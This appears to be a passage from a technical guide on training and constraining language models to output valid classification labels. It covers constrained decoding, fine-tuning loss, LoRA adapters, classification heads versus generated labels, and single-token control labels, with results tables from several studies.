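A mask that allows only label strings prevents the model from writing out its reasoning. If a task needs reasoning, the program can apply the mask only to the final answer. Nguyen and colleagues tested a method in which the model writes its reasoning without restrictions until it produces its end token. The program then starts constrained decoding instead of stopping. The method added fewer than 15 tokens to each answer in their experiments.

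A second method uses two requests, which nearly doubles the number of tokens. The first request gets a free-form answer, and the second converts it to the required format. A third method puts the reasoning in a JSON field before the answer, so the format applies from the start. The table shows accuracy on the last-letter task, with the final answer constrained in every case.

| Model | Reasoning inside JSON | Free reasoning, then constrained answer | Two requests |
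|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.0% | 71.0% | 71.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.8% | 56.6% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.6% | 76.4% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.9% | 92.8% | 91.6% |

Most models did better with free reasoning, but Qwen3 8B did best when it reasoned inside JSON. Other experiments also support keeping the reasoning outside the format. When Schall and de Melo added a "thinking" field to the JSON answers in their reading comprehension test, Phi-3's score fell from 63.2% to 36.8%.

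Lee and colleagues compared both remedies with formatted answers written in one pass. Using two requests significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations and worsened it in two. Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad before answering improved accuracy in 43 and worsened it in 11.

These results come from tasks that require calculation or deduction, which many classification tasks don't. In the patent experiments, brief reasoning even made GPT-5-nano choose the wrong category much more often. Anyone adding reasoning to a classifier therefore needs to test its effect on labelled texts first.

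When a classifier reasons before giving a label, the program should save the reasoning along with the label. The reasoning can contain a refusal or a remark that no category fits, even if the mask then forces an ordinary label. It can also contradict the label, because the mask only ensures that the label is on the list.

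## Training the model on the correct label strings

Supervised fine-tuning changes the model's weights so that the correct label string becomes more probable, whereas better prompts and token masks leave the weights unchanged. Each training example pairs a prompt containing the text to classify with the gold label, written exactly as the parser expects it. T5 learned its labels this way in 2019, and the same method works for instruction-tuned models.

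### The training objective

For each pair, the training program puts the gold label after the prompt. The model then computes the probability of every label token, given the prompt and the correct tokens before it. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. Yousefiramandi and Cooney average it over $N$ training texts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t} \log p(\ell_{i,t} \mid x_i, \ell_{i,1}, \ldots, \ell_{i,t-1})$$

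Here $x_i$ is the prompt for text $i$ and $\ell_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of its gold label. Training adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the loss, which raises the probability that the model writes the whole gold label.

In the film review example, the model gave "The" a first-token probability of 0.40, "very" 0.35 and "neutral" 0.25. The gold label is "very positive". If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.80 after "very", and then a probability of 0.60 to ending the answer there, the loss for this review is −ln(0.35 × 0.80 × 0.60) = 1.78. If training raised the three probabilities to 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, the loss would fall to 0.17.

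The gold tokens can gain probability only if other tokens lose it.

| Position | Gold token | Format errors that lose probability | Wrong labels that lose probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | "very" (0.35) | "The" (0.40) | "neutral" (0.25) |
| After "very" | "positive" (0.80) | "good" and others (0.15) | "negative" (0.05) |
| After "very positive" | end of answer (0.60) | a full stop or line break, then an explanation (0.40) | none |

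The size of each change follows from the formula. At each position, the loss pushes the raw score of the gold token up in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and pushes every other token's score down in proportion to its own probability. For the first token, "very" goes up by 0.65, "The" goes down by 0.40 and "neutral" by 0.25. Applying these changes directly to the scores would give "very" a probability of 0.59, "The" 0.24 and "neutral" 0.17, so greedy decoding would now start with "very". (Real training changes the weights behind the scores, usually by much less at each step.)

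When the correct label starts with "very", the loss treats "The" and "neutral" alike, although "The" leads to a format failure and "neutral" to a wrong category. Training on a neutral review instead raises the probability of "neutral" and lowers that of "very", so the model has to learn from the text which of the two to write. Every example lowers the probability of "The", whatever the review says. The format should therefore be easier to learn than the categories.

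The loss includes only the label tokens. The program masks the prompt, so the model receives it as input but isn't trained to predict it. Halterman and Keith included the whole codebook in each training prompt, which for the party manifestos meant more than 5,000 tokens before a label of a few tokens. Without the mask, most of the loss would have come from predicting the same codebook repeatedly. They masked the prompt partly to speed up training, though they note that some research found better results when the loss included it.

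Training raises the probability of a label after a particular kind of prompt, so the user needs to keep the same template afterwards. Yousefiramandi and Cooney's training prompt lists the choices, states the output format, gives the text and ends with "ANSWER:" and the gold label. Their test prompt is identical except that the answer is blank. If someone replaced "ANSWER:" with "Category:" or dropped a line break, the prompt would differ from those the model was trained on. Chat-template markers and the space before the label also need to match.

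### Training the model to stop

The gold answer should include the end token. Otherwise, the model learns to write the label but not to stop after it.

In *LLM-as-Jev*, Li and Wagle (2026) show what can happen without training on the correct label strings. They trained models to choose from numbered options. Each prompt ended in "Best answer: [", so the model only had to write a number and a closing bracket. Their basic loss compared only tokens that could continue a valid option and ignored everything after the bracket. Qwen3.5-4B stopped correctly on all 231 test questions before training, but after training with this loss alone, it kept writing on 69 of them. In 44 cases it ran to the 32-token limit, mostly with an explanation, and in the other 25 it added the option's label.

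The problem did not show up in the accuracy figures, because the program read only the number at the start of each reply. Li and Wagle fixed it by adding a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions, including those at the start of the reply and just after the bracket. With the full penalty, the 4-billion-parameter model stopped correctly every time and was 80.1% accurate, compared with 79.7% without the penalty. The smaller Qwen3-0.6B ran to the token limit on 176 questions without the penalty and on one with it.

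### Low-rank adapters

Updating billions of weights takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the model uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition. The number $r$ is the rank. With $d$ = 4,096 and $r$ = 16, the two thin matrices have 131,072 weights between them, compared with 16.8 million in $W$.

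A variant called QLoRA also stores the frozen weights in 4 bits each instead of the usual 16, which cuts the memory they take to about a quarter. This let Yousefiramandi and Cooney train models with up to 8 billion parameters on one graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Halterman and Keith needed between 1 hour 40 minutes and almost 18 hours to train Mistral 7B on their three datasets with a single card. The loss levelled off after about a tenth of the training examples, so shorter training might have been enough.

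Training can alter a model's other behavior even when it changes fewer weights. When Li and Wagle trained with LoRA and no penalty, the larger model still continued writing after the bracket on nine questions, and the smaller one reached the token limit on 108.

### Format failures before and after tuning

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Quality Enhancement on the Basis of Diversity with Large Language Models*, counted format failures before and after fine-tuning all the weights of Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model. An output counted as a failure if it broke the required format or gave a label that wasn't on the list. Five of the six datasets contain film or customer reviews, and the sixth, AG News, contains news articles.

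Before tuning, more than 10% of outputs failed on three of the datasets with two labels, "positive" and "negative". After tuning, no outputs failed on any of the six datasets. The column for valid answers below is calculated from the published counts, assuming that failures were scored as wrong.

| Dataset | Labels | Failures before | Failures after | Accuracy before | Accuracy before, valid answers only | Accuracy after |
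|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 2 | 156 of 1,066 (14.6%) | 0 | 76.8% | 90.0% | 92.7% |
| CR | 2 | 56 of 376 (14.9%) | 0 | 80.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| SST-2 | 2 | 227 of 1,821 (12.5%) | 0 | 83.7% | 95.6% | 97.5% |
| IMDb | 2 | 1,094 of 25,000 (4.4%) | 0 | 90.3% | 94.4% | 97.3% |
| SST-5 | 5 | 2 of 2,210 (0.1%) | 0 | 43.8% | 43.8% | 61.6% |
| AG News | 4 | 167 of 7,600 (2.2%) | 0 | 69.6% | 71.2% | 95.4% |

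(For SST-5, the text of the paper gives a failure rate of 0.5%, which does not match the two failures in its table. For IMDb, the table prints 4.2%, slightly less than the count implies.)

The gains in accuracy have different causes on different datasets. On CR, 95% of the untuned model's valid answers were already correct, so fixing the format could explain the entire gain. On AG News and SST-5, format failures were too rare to explain more than a small part of the gain, so the model must have become better at choosing categories.

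Zeng and colleagues suggest that many failures occurred because some reviews fit neither of the two categories. Their explanation fits the results on SST-5, which draws on the same collection of film reviews as SST-2 but has five labels, including "neutral", and had almost no failures. If they are right, tuning taught the model to assign "positive" or "negative" even to reviews it would otherwise have called something else, which a mask would also have forced it to do.

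The researchers also found no format failures when they trained the model on only about half of each dataset, selected for variety and for difficult examples. For CR, this was 1,720 examples.

### Writing the label or training a head

Yousefiramandi and Cooney compared two ways of training a language model to classify patents: teaching it to write the label and adding a classification head. Their single-label dataset has five categories of data storage and networking technology, with 1,481 texts for training, 371 for validation and 400 for testing. Their multi-label WIPO dataset has 14 categories of vision technology, such as "Smart Eyewear", with 1,731 texts for training, 424 for validation and 533 for testing.

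The researchers tested models with 270 million to about 21 billion parameters. They trained the heads together with LoRA adapters of rank 8 or 16. For generation, they used rank-64 adapters, masked the prompt and trained for five passes through the data. The table shows micro-F1 for the five models in their direct comparison, which used rank-16 adapters for the heads.

| Model | Single-label, head | Single-label, generation | WIPO, head | WIPO, generation |
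|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.847 | 0.770 | 0.787 | 0.784 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.604 | 0.800 | 0.602 | 0.762 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.828 | 0.823 | 0.797 | 0.785 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.849 | 0.828 | 0.779 | 0.805 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.826 | 0.853 | 0.772 | 0.819 |

Neither method is consistently better. Yousefiramandi and Cooney also tested whether a leading head and a leading generator differed significantly on each dataset. They compared Llama 3.2 3B with a head at rank 8 against Mistral 7B on the single-label set and against an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B on WIPO. The *p*-values were 0.24 and 0.51, and both 95% confidence intervals for the difference in F1 included zero (−0.010 to 0.050 and −0.003 to 0.047).

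Variation between training runs makes even these results uncertain. When the head was retrained for the significance tests, it scored 0.858 on WIPO, compared with 0.785 in the original run. That difference is larger than most of the gaps between the two methods. The generator scored 0.85, so it would have been clearly ahead if the original run had been used.

Some heads also failed to train. For Llama 3.2 3B at rank 8, one of four runs on the single-label set and three of four on WIPO ended with an F1 below 0.5, and Yousefiramandi and Cooney excluded these runs. All the generator runs in that comparison succeeded. However, in a separate test of how the head should read the internal state, the same head configuration succeeded in all four WIPO runs, with a mean F1 of 0.866. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

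A head that fails to train still returns a valid category for every text, so a compliance check can't detect the problem. On AG News, for example, Llama 3.2 1B with a head at rank 8 scored 0.239, slightly worse than random guessing among four categories. The other heads and all the generators scored between 0.91 and 0.93.

Heads reached these scores with 5.6 to 42 million trainable parameters in the direct comparison, while generation used 45 to 168 million. Yousefiramandi and Cooney conclude that generation is competitive on multi-label tasks only with at least 100 million trainable parameters. The evidence for that threshold is weak because they did not test generation with smaller adapters on the same models. In their wider set of models, gpt-oss-20b scored 0.81 on WIPO with 32 million.

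On the single-label set, Mistral 7B classified 0.73 texts per second with a classification head and 0.23 by generating the label, but on WIPO generation was slightly faster. ModernBERT, a BERT-type model with 149 million parameters, classified about 93 texts per second on the single-label set. It scored 0.852 there and 0.806 on WIPO, so a small encoder may be the better choice when the categories are fixed and labelled data is available.

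The researchers also used distillation, training ModernBERT to imitate Llama 3.2 3B with a head. The distilled model scored 0.845 and 0.851, compared with 0.873 and 0.858 for the larger model. On WIPO, it clearly outperformed ModernBERT trained on the gold labels alone.

### Did the model learn the format or the task?

With prompting alone, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct had a micro-F1 of 0.21 on the single-label patents and 0.17 on WIPO. Fine-tuning it to write the labels raised these scores to 0.82 and 0.81. The gain comes from learning both the format and the task, and Yousefiramandi and Cooney do not separate the two effects.

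Running the untuned model with a mask that allows only valid labels would help separate tuning's effect on label validity from its effect on category choice. Most of the remaining gap to the tuned model would then reflect the tuned model's better choices of category.

Li and Wagle's results allow this comparison for the dataset with 77 types of banking query. They scored the valid options directly, which rules out format failures, and also let the untuned models write their answers.

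| Model | Untuned, written answer | Untuned, valid options only | Tuned, valid options only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 21.9% | 22.2% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 68.5% | 69.0% | 75.2% |

Ruling out invalid answers raised accuracy by no more than half a point, so almost all the improvement came from choosing better among the valid labels. Li and Wagle write that tuning taught the small model "basic format compliance", but these figures don't support that in the usual sense of producing valid answers. The model may instead have learned to match each category to its number, a skill that small models often lack, as Cook and Song found with letters. The prompt also supplied the start of the answer, which made the format unusually easy to follow.

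Halterman and Keith's results for the reports of violence in Pakistan also suggest that training improves more than formatting. Mistral 7B's weighted F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.82 after training, although all 24 of the untuned model's answers that they had read were compliant. On the party manifestos, where 45% of the sampled answers had been non-compliant before training, F1 rose from 0.15 to 0.38. Better formatting could explain some of that gain, but they did not count non-compliant answers again after training.

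### Single-token labels

If every label is one token, the model can't start a label and finish it wrongly. *Koa-decision* (Dai, Pentyala and colleagues, 2026), a system from Salesforce, extends the vocabulary with up to 500 control tokens for this purpose. These tokens have no meaning of their own. The prompt assigns one to each category, for example control token 1 to "Negative" and control token 2 to "Positive", and the model answers with one of them.

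Training uses the loss at that single position. A softmax over the control tokens' scores gives the probability of each category, as in a classification head. A classification head ties each row of weights to one category, but Dai and colleagues shuffled the assignment of tokens to categories across training examples, so the model had to read the prompt to find out what each token meant.

To test this, they gave Gemma 3 27B ten new random assignments of tokens to 30 categories of intent in dialogues with text and video. Its mean accuracy was 61.6%, close to the 62.7% it reached with the original assignment. The accuracies ranged from 59.2% to 63.4%, so the choice of tokens still had some effect.

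The next table compares two tuned models with three larger commercial models that received only a prompt. SST-2 and Amazon are sets of reviews. Intent routing uses 587 messages to a Salesforce assistant, and the voice task is to decide whether a speaker has finished speaking. According to Dai and colleagues, none of the models had trained on these datasets.

| Model | SST-2 | Amazon | Intent routing | Voice |
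|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, tuned | 95.8% | 96.6% | 81.4% | 94.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, tuned | 92.9% | 95.3% | 85.5% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.6% | 96.4% | 84.0% | 96.9% |
| Claude 4.8 Opus | 96.3% | 97.1% | 87.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 96.8% | 97.4% | 87.1% | 95.2% |

On intent routing, the tuned system took a median of 0.53 seconds per message, 1.9 to 7.5 times faster than the commercial models tested. Differences in model size and hardware may account for part of this. Comparing the same model before and after tuning is more informative. On the Amazon reviews, Gemma 3 27B's time per text fell from 0.111 seconds before tuning to 0.055 after in batches of two, and from 0.0090 to 0.0068 seconds in batches of 32.

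*General Decision Models* (2026) gets a one-step answer without adding tokens. It uses the labels "A" to "Z" and then pairs such as "AA", keeping only those that the tokenizer already treats as single tokens. The first 255 were enough for all its tests. The program compares the labels' probabilities at the start of the answer, and the model needs no training.

An untuned model may favour some letters or positions in the option list. In *AnyJev Technical Report*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) correct for both without changing the model's weights. They use unlabelled inputs to estimate how much the model favours each label, and they average its answers over rotations of the list. On two tasks with 20 options, the rotations lowered the rate at which reordering changed the answer from 0.33 to 0.14 on one task and 0.18 on the other. Accuracy rose for all 11 models on both tasks. However, a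 full set of rotations requires processing the prompt once per option.

These systems are often called decision models, after Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option instead of text. Special training does not always make a decision model better than an ordinary model. *Measure Before You Train* (2026) cites a community test on 56 triage tasks in which an unmodified Qwen3.5-9B beat all 14 decision models.

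Koa-decision's training also lowered accuracy in some tests. Mistral 3 24B's accuracy fell from 74.7% to 70.9% on the banking queries, though it rose from 78.1% to 81.9% on tweet topics. On requests in six languages, it fell from 78.4% to 68.7%. Accuracy on the English requests also fell, from 81.1% to 70.6%, so the all-English training data that Dai and colleagues blame for the drop can't be the whole explanation.

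### New categories, changed prompts and rare combinations

Suppose the film-review classifier needs a fourth label, "mixed". A user can add it to the prompt, but the model was tuned on thousands of examples with one of the other three labels as the answer, and each example lowered the probability of "mixed". The model may therefore rarely use the new label. A classification head can't use it until someone adds a row of weights and trains it. Shuffled control tokens were designed for this situation, since any unused token can stand for a new category. The losses on banking queries show that this flexibility still needs testing on each new label set.

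Training is especially likely to make a model underuse labels for texts that fit no category. Li and Wagle first trained Qwen3.5-4B on 95,461 examples, about half of them requests to sort by intent. "None of these" was the right answer in only 250. On their 231 test questions, the average probability the model gave to such catch-all options fell from 0.056 to 0.010, and overall accuracy fell from 81.4% to 74.9%. The model also answered "yes" to 49 of 74 yes-or-no questions, up from 36, although "yes" was correct for only 35. Training on a more varied set of 9,000 examples, with more "none" and "unknown" answers, brought accuracy back to 81.4%.

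Performance can also suffer when later inputs differ from the training prompts. Yousefiramandi and Cooney report that their generators were more sensitive than the heads to small changes in wording or formatting, which led to errors in reading the labels. Their comparison of answer formats, in which micro-F1 on WIPO ranged from 0.262 to 0.838, illustrates this sensitivity but doesn't show the effect of changing a template after training, because they trained the model separately for each format. Li and Wagle measured the effect of text length. With 9,000 fairly short training examples, Qwen3.5-4B answered 23 of 37 long questions correctly. With 30,000, it answered only 17. A mixture with 3,000 long examples brought the number back to 22. A classifier trained on short film reviews might therefore do worse on long essays, even with the same template.

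In multi-label tasks, many combinations of labels never appear in training. The 14 WIPO categories allow 16,384 combinations, and the 1,731 training texts can cover at most about a tenth of them. The loss also trains the model to decide when to close the list. If most training texts have one label, the model is mostly trained to close the list after the first, which could make it omit labels from texts that need several.

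Yousefiramandi and Cooney suggest that generation handled rare combinations better than the head did, citing its higher scores on a few rare categories. But a category can be rare without appearing in unusual combinations. The common categories they name, such as chemistry and electrical engineering, also don't appear in their list of the 14 labels, so it is unclear which data the analysis describes. A direct test would compare accuracy on combinations that occurred in the training data with accuracy on those that did not.
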